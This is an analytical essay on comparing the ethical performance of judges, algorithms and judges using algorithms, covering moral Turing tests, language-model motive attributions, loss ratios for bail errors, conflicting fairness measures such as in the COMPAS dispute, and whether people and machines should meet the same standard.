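Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, distinguish attributing morality, as when someone calls an act good, from performing a moral act. For example, a person can explain convincingly why helping a stranger is right but never help one. They argue that the moral Turing test measures only attribution, even in the version that uses descriptions of actions, since a description is not an action. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, also call the test insufficient for evaluating how an autonomous system behaves. They prefer verification, in which designers make a system transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms behind its decisions, so that others can check them.

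The objection is strong against the studies described so far. GPT-4 explained why robbery is wrong, but it had no opportunity to act on that judgement. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note that a language model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. They reviewed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models and found only two that placed the model in an interactive scenario, where its choices affect what happens next. The others mostly posed fixed questions.

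The objection is weaker against a blind comparison of real decisions. A bail file records what a judge or an automatic rule did, and appeal courts assess conduct from such records. Thomas and Hussain are right that reading the file is not the same as watching the decision, but an accurate record of a real decision is direct evidence about conduct, unlike an essay about an imaginary one. An evaluator can therefore answer much of the objection by giving raters decisions that took effect, with the decision-maker's identity removed.

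Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that passing the test is enough to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally, while failing it leaves the question open. Diane Proudfoot responded the same year, and Bohn replied to her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). A comparison of ethical performance doesn't have to settle their dispute, but the reversal in the five-dimension study is a reason to doubt that a single pass is enough.

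Verification, like DARPA's test ports, has no equivalent for people, so it can help to approve a suitably built machine but cannot rank it against a judge. It is also hard to apply to a language model, which does not store its norms as a readable list of rules.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A program can match people's moral verdicts in one case for reasons that will make it disagree with them in the next. Kilov and colleagues compare this to predicting people's answers to mathematical questions, including their mistakes, without being competent at mathematics.

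In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) looked for such hidden differences. In their scenario, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five language models rated the physician's moral character and likely motives on scales from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from a sample of 125 people.

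| Rating of the physician | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated the physician's character more highly when she reported the fraud. But people thought she was doing her duty, perhaps with some hostility towards a colleague, while every model also attributed to her a stronger wish to help. Hostile motives were less closely associated with poor character ratings in four of the five models than in people. These models might therefore judge a physician who reported a colleague out of spite more leniently than people would, and a blind rating of verdicts in the original scenario would not reveal this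 difference.

The physician is fictional, so neither set of motives is the correct one, and the models' more charitable reading is not in itself an ethical failure. Wu and Dreher also caution that the ratings do not show how a person or a model reached a judgement. The models they tested include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer systems have since surpassed.

Of the 69 evaluations in the review by Snoswell and colleagues, 33 asked for an explanation, but this may not solve the problem. Wu and Dreher point out that a model's explanation need not reflect the information that shaped its answer. People's explanations can also be rationalisations.

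A more reliable test is to change one fact at a time. For a bail decision, an evaluator could prepare two files that differ only in whether the defendant missed a hearing last year, and two that differ only in the defendant's accent. A decision-maker with good reasons should be more cautious when the defendant missed a hearing and should ignore the accent. The test needs no access to anyone's thoughts, so it works equally well for a judge, a model or the two together. Models have failed similar tests. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. To compare models with people, an evaluator would have to give people the same altered cases and count how often the irrelevant details change their judgements.

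### Rating a joint answer

A blind rating could also include answers that a person and a machine produced together. Neither Aharoni and colleagues nor Kilov and colleagues included any, and no published blind moral rating appears to cover human, machine and joint answers.

Such a study would need answers to the same cases from people alone, from the machine alone and from people using the machine. Nobody can consider a case afresh after seeing the machine's answer, so each person would answer half the cases alone and the other half with the machine, with the halves swapped between people. It would be hard to guarantee online that people answering alone didn't use a chatbot. The evaluator would also have to use the same rule to select answers from each group. Both existing studies kept only the best human answers, and doing this for people working alone but not for people using the machine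 would put the joint answers at a disadvantage.

Style is a bigger problem when raters also judge joint human-machine answers than when they only compare a person with a machine. A joint answer reads like the machine's if the person pasted in the model's text and changed the verdict, but like a person's if they took one idea from the model and wrote the rest. Raters who like polished prose would favour the pasted answers. The evaluator would therefore need to have all three sets of answers rewritten in the same style and to the same length, and check that the rewriting kept the reasons intact. The evaluator should also keep each person's drafts and the machine's suggestions, because the final text alone does not show whether the person contributed anything.

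Detecting small differences between authors also requires many ratings. In the existing studies, the better author often won only 53 to 58% of comparisons, and a joint answer may differ even less from the machine answer it draws on. If raters prefer the joint answer 55% of the time, a direct comparison needs about 780 independent ratings for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Kilov and colleagues planned a minimum of eight raters on each of 12 cases for each pair of authors, which would provide 96 ratings.

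## Putting different harms on one scale

People who choose between two decisions in a blind rating weigh the harms of each but need not say how, whereas an evaluator who counts errors has to weigh them openly. A needless bail order and an offence by a released defendant are different harms to different people, and a decision-maker can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

### Weighted error and the loss ratio

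The simplest method converts both kinds of error into a single unit:

weighted error = share of false negatives + loss ratio × share of false positives.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call weighted error "classification risk". A false negative counts as 1, and a false positive counts as the loss ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, two needless bail orders count as much as one offence by someone the court released. At a ratio of 1, weighted error is the share of decisions that are wrong.

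Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released. The last four columns give the weighted error at four loss ratios, and lower is better.

| Decision-maker | False negatives | False positives | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 120 | 100 | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.320 |
| Machine alone | 60 | 200 | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.260 | 0.460 |
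| Judge with machine | 90 | 135 | 0.124 | 0.158 | 0.225 | 0.360 |

Which of the three is best depends on the loss ratio. Moving from the machine alone to the judge with the machine adds 30 false negatives and removes 65 false positives. This is an improvement if 65 times the loss ratio exceeds 30, which means a ratio above 30/65, or about 0.46. Moving from there to the judge alone adds another 30 false negatives but removes only 35 false positives, so it is an improvement only if the ratio is above 30/35, or about 0.86. The machine alone is therefore best below 0.46, the judge with the machine between 0.46 and 0.86, and the judge alone above 0.86.

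The judge with the machine falls between the judge alone and the machine alone on both kinds of error. A court could also get in-between results by tossing a coin to decide whether the judge or the machine handles each case, which would produce 90 false negatives and 150 false positives on average. The judge with the machine produces 15 fewer false positives than the coin toss would. Without that difference, it would not be the sole best option at any ratio.

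Both shares in the formula are shares of all 1,000 defendants. They are easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless defendants who are not released, and the false negative rate, which is the share of future offenders who are released. An evaluator who used these rates instead would divide the false positives by the 700 harmless defendants and the false negatives by the 300 future offenders. Each false negative would then count for more than twice as much as intended relative to a false positive, and the machine alone would come first at a ratio of 1.

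Because the ranking depends so heavily on the ratio, a study should report the range of ratios over which each decision-maker does best, so that readers can find the answer for their own values. Ben-Michael and colleagues do this for Dane County. When the outcome was missed hearings, the judge alone did better than the score alone at ratios of 1.63 and above. Near a ratio where the ranking changes, there may be too little data to tell which decision-maker is better, and the study should mark that range as undecided.

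The comparison should also include releasing everyone and requiring bail from everyone. In the example, releasing everyone produces 300 false negatives and no false positives, for a weighted error of 0.300 at any ratio. At a ratio of 2, this is lower than the weighted error of any of the three decision-makers in the table.

*The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) re-examines a model for predicting homicides. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department had decided that a missed homicide was ten times as bad as a false alarm, a loss ratio of 0.1. Among 33,190 cases, the model missed 198 of 348 future homicides and wrongly flagged 2,193 people. Measured in false alarms, the total harm was 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173, compared with 10 × 348 = 3,480 if nobody had been flagged. If a missed homicide were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same forecasts would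 have reduced the total harm by more than a third compared with flagging nobody.

### Choosing the ratio

Court records can show how long people stay in jail because they cannot pay, how many lose their jobs and how many released defendants commit violent offences, but deciding how many lost jobs are as bad as one assault requires a moral judgement. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) accordingly describes the relative weight given to different errors as a policy choice for stakeholders.

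Officials may find it easier to say how risky a defendant must be before they would want bail than to state a loss ratio. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) shows how to derive this threshold from the values of the four possible outcomes. If correct decisions carry no loss and *L* is the loss ratio, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). A court that wants bail for everyone with at least a one-in-three chance of offending is using a ratio of 0.5. The crossing points in the example correspond to thresholds of about 32% and 46%. Asking officials for a threshold reveals the ratio they are using, though they may be wrong to use it.

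Many institutions never explicitly choose how to weigh different harms. According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), most justice systems take no position on which error is worse or by how much, and validation reports for risk tools usually give only overall accuracy. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that ordinary regression software weighs both errors equally by default, which rarely matches what stakeholders want. The paper provisionally adopts a ratio of 2 for missed court dates, 20 times the ratio in Philadelphia. The difference is reasonable because a missed hearing is far less serious than a killing. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose engineers adjust the weights for safety, comfort and energy use until the car drives reliably in tests. Nobody claims those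 weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk among people on the road.

A single ratio also averages very different harms, since one needless bail order may lead to a night in jail and another to the loss of a home. An evaluator with enough information can give each type of harm its own weight. The formula also assigns no harm to correct decisions, although Long thinks it plausible that jailing people before trial violates their rights even if they would have offended. Counting each warranted bail order as a tenth as bad as a false negative would lower both crossing points by 10%, to about 0.42 and 0.77. The machine acting alone does worse by comparison because it imposes bail most often, both when it is warranted and when it is not.

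### How the errors fall on different groups

Weighted error adds up harms without regard to who suffers them, so an evaluator has to measure group disparity separately. Three measures are common.

Demographic parity requires a decision-maker to select, or burden, the same share of each group. Its conditional form compares only people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as being qualified for a job. Kaya and Bogers (2026) express both as ratios in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, dividing one group's selection rate by the other's. If a recruiter contacts 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.5. If 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the recruiter contacts only qualified people, the conditional ratio is 1. The conditional form depends on a fair definition of "qualified", because a requirement such as an unbroken employment record could exclude many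 women before the comparison begins. In Kaya and Bogers's Danish data, the ratio for women ranged from 0.70 for the software's top suggestions to 0.85 for recruiters who had looked at those suggestions.

Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalized odds, mean that each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A harmless defendant then has the same chance of getting bail in either group, and a future offender's chance of getting bail is also the same in both.

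Dividing the 1,000 defendants into two groups of 500 shows how these measures can diverge from weighted error. If released, 220 defendants in group A would offend (a base rate of 44%), as would 80 in group B (16%). Each decision-maker's totals are the same as before.

| | Judge alone | Machine alone | Judge with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted error at a ratio of 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.158 |
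| False positives, A and B | 40 and 60 | 80 and 120 | 99 and 36 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 14% and 14% | 29% and 29% | 35% and 9% |
| False negatives, A and B | 88 and 32 | 44 and 16 | 66 and 24 |
| False negative rate, A and B | 40% and 40% | 20% and 20% | 30% and 30% |
| Share who get bail, A and B | 34% and 22% | 51% and 37% | 51% and 18% |
| Share of those with bail who would offend, A and B | 77% and 44% | 69% and 35% | 61% and 61% |

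At a ratio of 0.5, the judge and machine together have the lowest weighted error. They also have the largest disparity in false positive rates and in the overall use of bail. With them, a harmless defendant in group A is about four times as likely to get bail as one in group B, while the two have the same chance with the judge alone or the machine alone.

None of the three satisfies demographic parity. The 80% test from recruitment, which compares selection rates, gives inconsistent results. Under the judge alone, group B's bail rate is 63% of group A's, which fails the test, but group A's release rate is 84% of group B's, which passes. Both ratios come from the same decisions, so an evaluator using this test must say whether it applies to the benefit or the burden.

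### Why fairness measures conflict

The last row of the table shows another kind of fairness, calibration between groups. A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score go on to offend equally often in each group. A yes-or-no decision meets the equivalent standard if the same share of those who get bail in each group would offend. The judge and machine together meet this standard exactly, but neither does alone, even though their error rates are equal.

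No one could fix this by deciding more carefully within the same limits on accuracy. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *m* its false negative rate and *v* the share of those with bail who would offend. The decision-maker correctly sets bail for a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, and each correct bail order comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* needless ones. Dividing by the harmless share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

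false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups and some of the bail is needless, the false positive rates differ whenever *p* differs. In the example, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.79 for group A and 0.19 for group B, which accounts for the fourfold difference.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a general version for risk scores. It required scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be the same in both groups for future offenders and for people who will not offend. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms, so a machine's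 violation of one condition is no reason to prefer a judge until someone has checked which conditions the judge violates. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates when base rates differ (*The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026).

A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, was about this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Both statements were correct, which was possible because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

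Long argues that calibration matters for fairness but equal false positive rates do not. He imagines a teacher whose B grades are correct 80% of the time in each of two classes. In the first class, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in the first class get a B, compared with 40% in the second, even though the teacher applied the same standard to everyone. In court, equalising false positive rates would mean setting bail for some defendants in the group with the lower base rate while releasing equally risky defendants in the other group.

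Kleinberg and colleagues explain that false positive rates still matter because harmless people in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Long's argument is convincing when the recorded outcome is the one that matters. But COMPAS is calibrated to rearrest, so proxy bias could make it exaggerate one group's offending. A large gap in false positive rates is a good reason to check for this bias, although it does not prove unfairness.

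Researchers also disagree about whether the loss ratio should be the same for everyone. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* says it should be the same for every group. Long would allow it to differ if detention harms one group more than others, which he thinks may be true of Black defendants and their communities.

The conflict would disappear if base rates were equal, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proposes addressing the social causes of the difference. Adjusting the data is not a substitute for addressing those causes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize the base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a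 disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) observes that researchers and practitioners have often responded to the conflict by building an audit around one measure. This is risky when comparing decision-makers. In the example, only the judge with the machine would fail an audit of error rates, while the other two would fail an audit of calibration.

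### Objections to a single number

A more basic objection is that benefits to other people cannot make up for some wrongs. Compared with the judge alone, the machine alone prevents 60 more offences and imposes 100 more needless bail orders, which is an improvement at a ratio of 0.5. But the people who needlessly go to jail gain nothing from this, and they may have a right not to be there. Counting rights violations as one more harm does not remove the problem. Long notes that many philosophers reject this "utilitarianism of rights", which Robert Nozick criticised in 1974, because it would permit violating one person's rights whenever that prevented enough violations elsewhere.

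If the objection ruled out every needless burden, it would rule out bail, because nobody can tell in advance exactly which defendants are harmless, and any court that sets bail will sometimes set it for them. Defenders of rights therefore need to say how much risk of a needless burden a person has to accept, and Long leaves this open. Their case is stronger when the wrong is deliberate. If a judge tries to please a newspaper by setting bail for a defendant she knows to be harmless, her decision adds one false positive to the weighted error, just as an honest mistake would.

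Someone could instead hold that avoiding needless bail always takes priority, however many offences result. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation between values "trumping". We could still rank the decision-makers by false positives, using false negatives only to break ties. The judge working alone would rank above the other two, but below a policy of releasing everyone.

Values that cannot be ranked at all are a greater difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The main argument that such options exist comes from examples like Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the two original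 careers are not equally good.

The same can happen with bail. At a loss ratio of 0.6, the judge alone and the machine alone have the same weighted error, 0.180. If the machine made one fewer of its 200 false positives, its weighted error would be lower than the judge's. An official who found neither option better might reasonably deny that a single bail order makes the machine better, and weighted error cannot represent that view. As Wang explains, a weighted sum assumes that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

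Some philosophers deny that incommensurable options exist and think there is always a ranking, though we may not know it. John Broome argues that "better" is vague, much as "bald" is. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on any of these views an official may be able to exclude some ratios even if she can't name a single correct one. If she rejects every ratio below 0.5 or above 0.8, the judge with the machine does best at every remaining ratio. If she accepts anything from 0.3 to 0.7, she can rule out the judge alone but must find another way to choose between the other two.

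### Separate scores, dominance and hard constraints

When people cannot agree even on a range of ratios, an evaluator can report a separate score for each value at stake. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues did this for rules that allocate donated livers. They simulated hundreds of policies and recorded measures including deaths, regional variation in access and how far the organs travelled. They left the choice among the best policies to the policy community. A report on bail could similarly give separate figures for offences, needless bail orders, the gap in false positive rates and breaches of court rules.

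A report that keeps the scores separate can still eliminate some options. One decision-maker dominates another if it is better on at least one score and worse on none, which can be checked without a loss ratio. None of the three decision-makers in the example dominates another. On error counts alone, the judge with the machine dominates the coin toss, which has as many false negatives and 15 more false positives. Adding a score for group disparity ends this dominance, because the coin toss has equal false positive rates in the two groups. Generally, the more values a report includes, the fewer options it can eliminate this way. Wang shows how weak the test can be with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because each is better than the other in at least one respect.

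Amartya Sen's account of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, allows people to choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. A series of such choices can still end badly. Suppose a court replaces the judge alone with the machine alone, and later replaces the machine with a judge who has a heavier caseload and makes 125 false negatives and 105 false positives. Neither replacement is dominated by what it replaces, but the court ends up with more errors of both kinds than it started with. To avoid this, the court would have to compare each proposal with its earlier arrangements as well as the current one.

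Hard constraints offer more guidance. The evaluator first excludes any decision-maker that crosses a fixed limit and then ranks the rest by weighted error. This suits wrongs that should not be traded against anything, such as basing bail on a defendant's race. A constraint can also limit disparities. If the false positive rates of the two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points, the judge with the machine is excluded because the gap is 27 points. The machine alone is then best below a ratio of 0.6, and the judge alone is best above it.

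A limit on disparity needs some tolerance. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* points out that random error would make the estimated rates differ slightly even if the true rates were identical, so requiring exact equality would exclude every risk assessment. How much tolerance to allow is another moral judgement, and a limit of 30 points would have allowed the judge with the machine. The choice of measure matters even more. If the limit of 10 points applied to the share of people granted bail who would have offended, it would exclude both the judge alone and the machine alone, leaving only the judge with the machine. An evaluator should therefore fix both the measure and the limit before seeing any results.

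## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

A court that has chosen its measure of harm must still decide whether to hold a judge, a machine and a judge working with a machine to the same standard. It can decide separately whether all three should be scored by the same measure, reach the same level of performance and explain their decisions in the same way. For example, it could score all three by weighted error but accept an error of up to 0.17 from a judge and only 0.12 from a machine. It could also accept a few spoken sentences as a judge's explanation while requiring the machine's maker to publish the formula.

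The court needs a common measure to compare judges with the machine. If it counted needless bail orders against judges but only missed offenders against the machine, it would not learn which does better. People who argue about double standards mostly disagree about what level of performance and what explanation to require from each.

### The case for an equal bar

The argument for requiring the same level from everyone has four steps:

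1. A wrong decision does the same harm to the person affected, whoever makes it.
2. How many errors a court should accept depends on how much harm they do.
3. So a court should accept the same number of errors from a machine as from a person.
4. If it accepts fewer from the machine, it may keep a human practice that harms more people.

Holding machines to a stricter standard than people can harm many people. Suppose a court makes 1,000 bail decisions a month. Judges wrongly impose bail in 50 of them and a machine would do so in 30, but the court will not use the machine until it gets down to 10. Each month of waiting, 20 more people are wrongly given bail orders, or 480 over two years. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) likewise argue in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that demanding perfection from self-driving cars and software that detects skin cancer sacrifices the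 people whom imperfect machines would have saved.

The harm a decision causes can depend on who or what makes it. A hostile judge who jails a defendant also insults her, and a defendant jailed by a formula may feel that nobody listened to her. A court can count these harms when it measures performance and still hold judges and formulas to the same standard.

The second step leaves out how sure the court is of the machine's error rate. If a machine makes 20 errors in 500 test cases, its measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6%. A court whose judges err 5% of the time may reasonably ask for more tests or a better score. It should ask the same of a new judge, though it will usually know more about how judges behave.

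The fourth step assumes that the machine will not improve faster if the court refuses to use it. Suppose that the refusal leads the developer to cut the machine's errors from 30 a month to 10 within two months. The court makes 40 more needless bail orders during the wait than it would have made with the original machine, but the better machine then prevents 20 a month, which makes up the difference in another two months. Whether a strict standard protects people therefore depends on how the developer responds and on whether the court has a third option, such as a judge who uses the machine.

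A stricter standard for machines acting alone also creates a loophole. An institution whose software fails that standard can add an official who approves every output without reading it, and then claim the more lenient human standard. To prevent this, the court would have to measure what the official changes.

### What explanation each one owes

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) oppose a double standard for explanations. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their case to two premises: opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to complain that the machines should be more transparent.

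There is good evidence that people are opaque, even to themselves. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures, and most participants sincerely explained a choice they had not made. A judge's stated reasons also may not reflect how she reached her decision, since she may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent.

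According to Zerilli and colleagues, a useful human explanation names the few aims, beliefs and considerations that mattered most, rather than describing what happened in the person's brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, in contrast to the design stance, which explains how a system's parts work. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should also give intentional-stance explanations. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that her night-time trips counted against her, and that she would have got the cheapest rate if they had made up no more than 10% of her driving. Zerilli and colleagues object to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which was willing to delay systems whose decisions cannot be fully explained, even if that meant less accurate decisions.

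Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied by citing the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which pushed the nose down. Taking the intentional stance and saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply does not help anyone prevent the next crash. Investigators needed to know that the design let one faulty sensor have this effect. Engineers can inspect and change software far more easily than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think that engineers have more responsibility for what software does and owe a fuller account of it.

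They add that some neural networks combine their inputs in ways that don't match any human concept. A second program can produce a plausible summary of the network's reasons, but nobody can be sure that the summary is faithful. They conclude that only a design explanation is available for such systems.

The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. A defendant who wants to contest bail needs to know which facts counted against her, and she could not learn that from a list of a network's weights. An investigator who wants to stop the same error from recurring does need access to the design. So a court can owe every defendant the same kind of reasons and still require more documentation for a machine. Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about uninterpretable networks seems to be an argument against using them for bail, because a defendant has nothing to contest if nobody can translate the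 design explanation into reasons.

Hill accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines but denies that their opacity is equally risky. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we have a fair idea of what they will produce. Machines change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so machines might discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. This argument is stronger for a system that can take many kinds of action than for a bail formula with two possible outputs. But it is still a reason to test the formula on unusual cases that a court would not bother to test on a judge.

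Giving reasons may also change how people behave afterwards. In follow-up experiments on the swapped faces, participants tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had first picked. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. A recruiter who says that she rejected someone for lack of experience has given herself a reason to treat the next inexperienced candidate the same way, and colleagues can criticise her if she doesn't. When a program generates an explanation after the fact, the explanation doesn't constrain its later decisions unless its designers build that in. An evaluator can check whether the later decisions of both people and machines match the stated reasons.

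### When errors happen together

The most common argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that one machine can repeat an error thousands of times. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country. They think higher stakes justify more scrutiny whether a person or a machine decides. But the number of decisions one machine makes also affects how errors cluster, which an average error rate does not show.

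Suppose that each of *n* decisions has a probability *p* of being wrong, and that the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of *ρ*. The average number of errors is *np*, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

With 1,000 decisions and a 5% error rate, every arrangement in this table averages 50 errors, but the standard deviation depends on *ρ*, the correlation between errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 7. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 23. If the decisions are either all right or all wrong, *ρ* is 1 and the standard deviation is about 218.

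| Arrangement | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 400 errors |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 7 | practically none |
| 20 judges with 50 cases each, each judge right in all or wrong in all | 49 | practically none |
| Judges who adopt the answer of an all-or-nothing machine half the time | 109 | 5% |
| One all-or-nothing machine | 218 | 5% |

The third row shows that a joint decision-maker can have the same risk. Judges who decide independently half the time cut the standard deviation in half, but in the 5% of cases where the machine fails, they still make about 525 errors between them.

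Errors happen together when a single cause, such as a corrupted data feed or a new law that the software does not reflect, affects many cases. Human errors can also share a cause, for instance when every judge in a district reads the same alarming newspaper story. Using one formula does not by itself make errors happen together. If defendants arrive at random and the formula is wrong about 5% of them, the number of errors varies just as it would with independent judges who had the same error rate.

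Clustering matters most when the harm from each error depends on how many others there are. Suppose an appeal court can quickly correct 100 wrongful bail orders a month. If errors were independent, it would almost never fall behind. With the all-or-nothing machine, it would leave 900 orders uncorrected in one month out of 20, or 45 a month on average. Reducing that average to one would require cutting the machine's chance of failure from 5% to about 0.1%. Holding everyone to the same limit on uncorrected wrongful orders would therefore require a much lower error rate from the machine.

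Besides requiring a lower error rate from the machine, the court could introduce it in a few courtrooms at a time, or arrange for its use to stop automatically after a sudden rise in bail orders. Shared errors also have an advantage, because 1,000 identical mistakes are easier to notice than 50 unrelated ones and can all be fixed with one repair.

Repetition can also concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. If they err independently, all ten will reject about six suitable applicants in a million. If they all use the same software and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, all ten will reject 30% of suitable applicants. Each employer's error rate is the same either way, so no employer would discover the problem by checking its own record.

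### Accountability and appeal

A judge who behaves badly risks disgrace or dismissal, and a machine does not. Zerilli and colleagues think this counts against people, if anything. We threaten officials with penalties because they have motives that can lead them to behave badly, which machines lack.

But the people who build, sell and buy the machine do have motives. A vendor may skip an expensive test, and an agency may buy the cheapest product. Penalties can also fund compensation and make somebody responsible for preventing a repeat. Weak accountability is therefore a reason to name a responsible person or company before using a machine. It justifies requiring a lower error rate only if nobody will take on that responsibility, because each error then does more lasting harm.

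The comparison can include how easily people can appeal. Suppose that judges make 50 wrongful bail orders in 1,000 cases and defendants quickly get 40% of them overturned, which leaves 30. A machine makes 40 in the same number of cases, but defendants find its decisions harder to contest and get 10% overturned, which leaves 36. The machine makes fewer errors but does more lasting harm. It could match the judges by making no more than 33 wrongful orders, or the court could improve its appeals process until defendants got 25% of the machine's errors overturned.

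An evaluator should use the actual rate at which people succeed on appeal, since the right to appeal a human decision can be weak in practice. Zerilli and colleagues point out that courts often require permission to appeal, and that appeal judges are reluctant to question a trial judge's discretion or her view of a witness. A machine should not have to meet a standard of reviewability that judges do not meet in practice.

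### Which human to compare with

"As good as a person" could refer to the average practitioner, the best one, the one the machine would replace, or the standard the law requires of all of them.

Suppose five judges each decide 200 of a court's 1,000 cases, assigned at random. Their error rates are 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 13%, which average 6%. A machine's error rate is 5%.

| What the court does | Wrong decisions |
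|---|---|
| Keeps all five judges | 60 |
| Replaces all five | 50 |
| Replaces only the two worst | 42 |
| Replaces only the best | 66 |

The machine does better than the average judge, so replacing every judge with it would be an improvement. Replacing only the two worst judges would be better still. A court would miss both improvements if it required the machine to match its best judge. If it looked only at the average, it might replace its best judge and end up with more errors than if it had kept her. To predict the effect of a change, an evaluator therefore has to compare the machine with whoever would otherwise decide the cases it would take over. The best judge is the right comparison if the court could realistically bring the other judges up to her level or send her those cases.

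According to Bonnefon and colleagues, several policy reports on self-driving cars use the average driver as the minimum standard. That average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted, so a car that only just meets that standard could be more dangerous than the careful driver who buys it.

A legal duty does not depend on how well people usually perform it. If the law requires a hearing in every case and judges skip it in one case in ten, a machine that skips it in one in twenty improves on current practice but still breaks the law. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, takes this approach to explanations and recommends holding administrative decisions that use AI to the existing standard for explaining human decisions. The agency would remain fully responsible and would have to answer questions in ordinary language, however it reached the decision.

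### Arkin's argument about soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin defended research on autonomous weapons by comparing robots with the soldiers they would replace. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a military robot has to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, but does not have to be perfect. He thought this might be possible because a robot does not act out of fear or revenge and can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to protect himself.

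If the prediction came true, some civilians would die because the robots were rejected. This is the most serious form of the argument for holding people and machines to the same standard, but there are several objections to it.

The laws of war set duties, and a commander cannot defend an unlawful attack by saying that other soldiers would have done worse. Outperforming soldiers may therefore be necessary for a robot but not enough. Robots and soldiers may also fail in different ways. A robot that never takes revenge could still mistake a surrendering fighter for an attacking one, and an overall error rate would not show this weakness.

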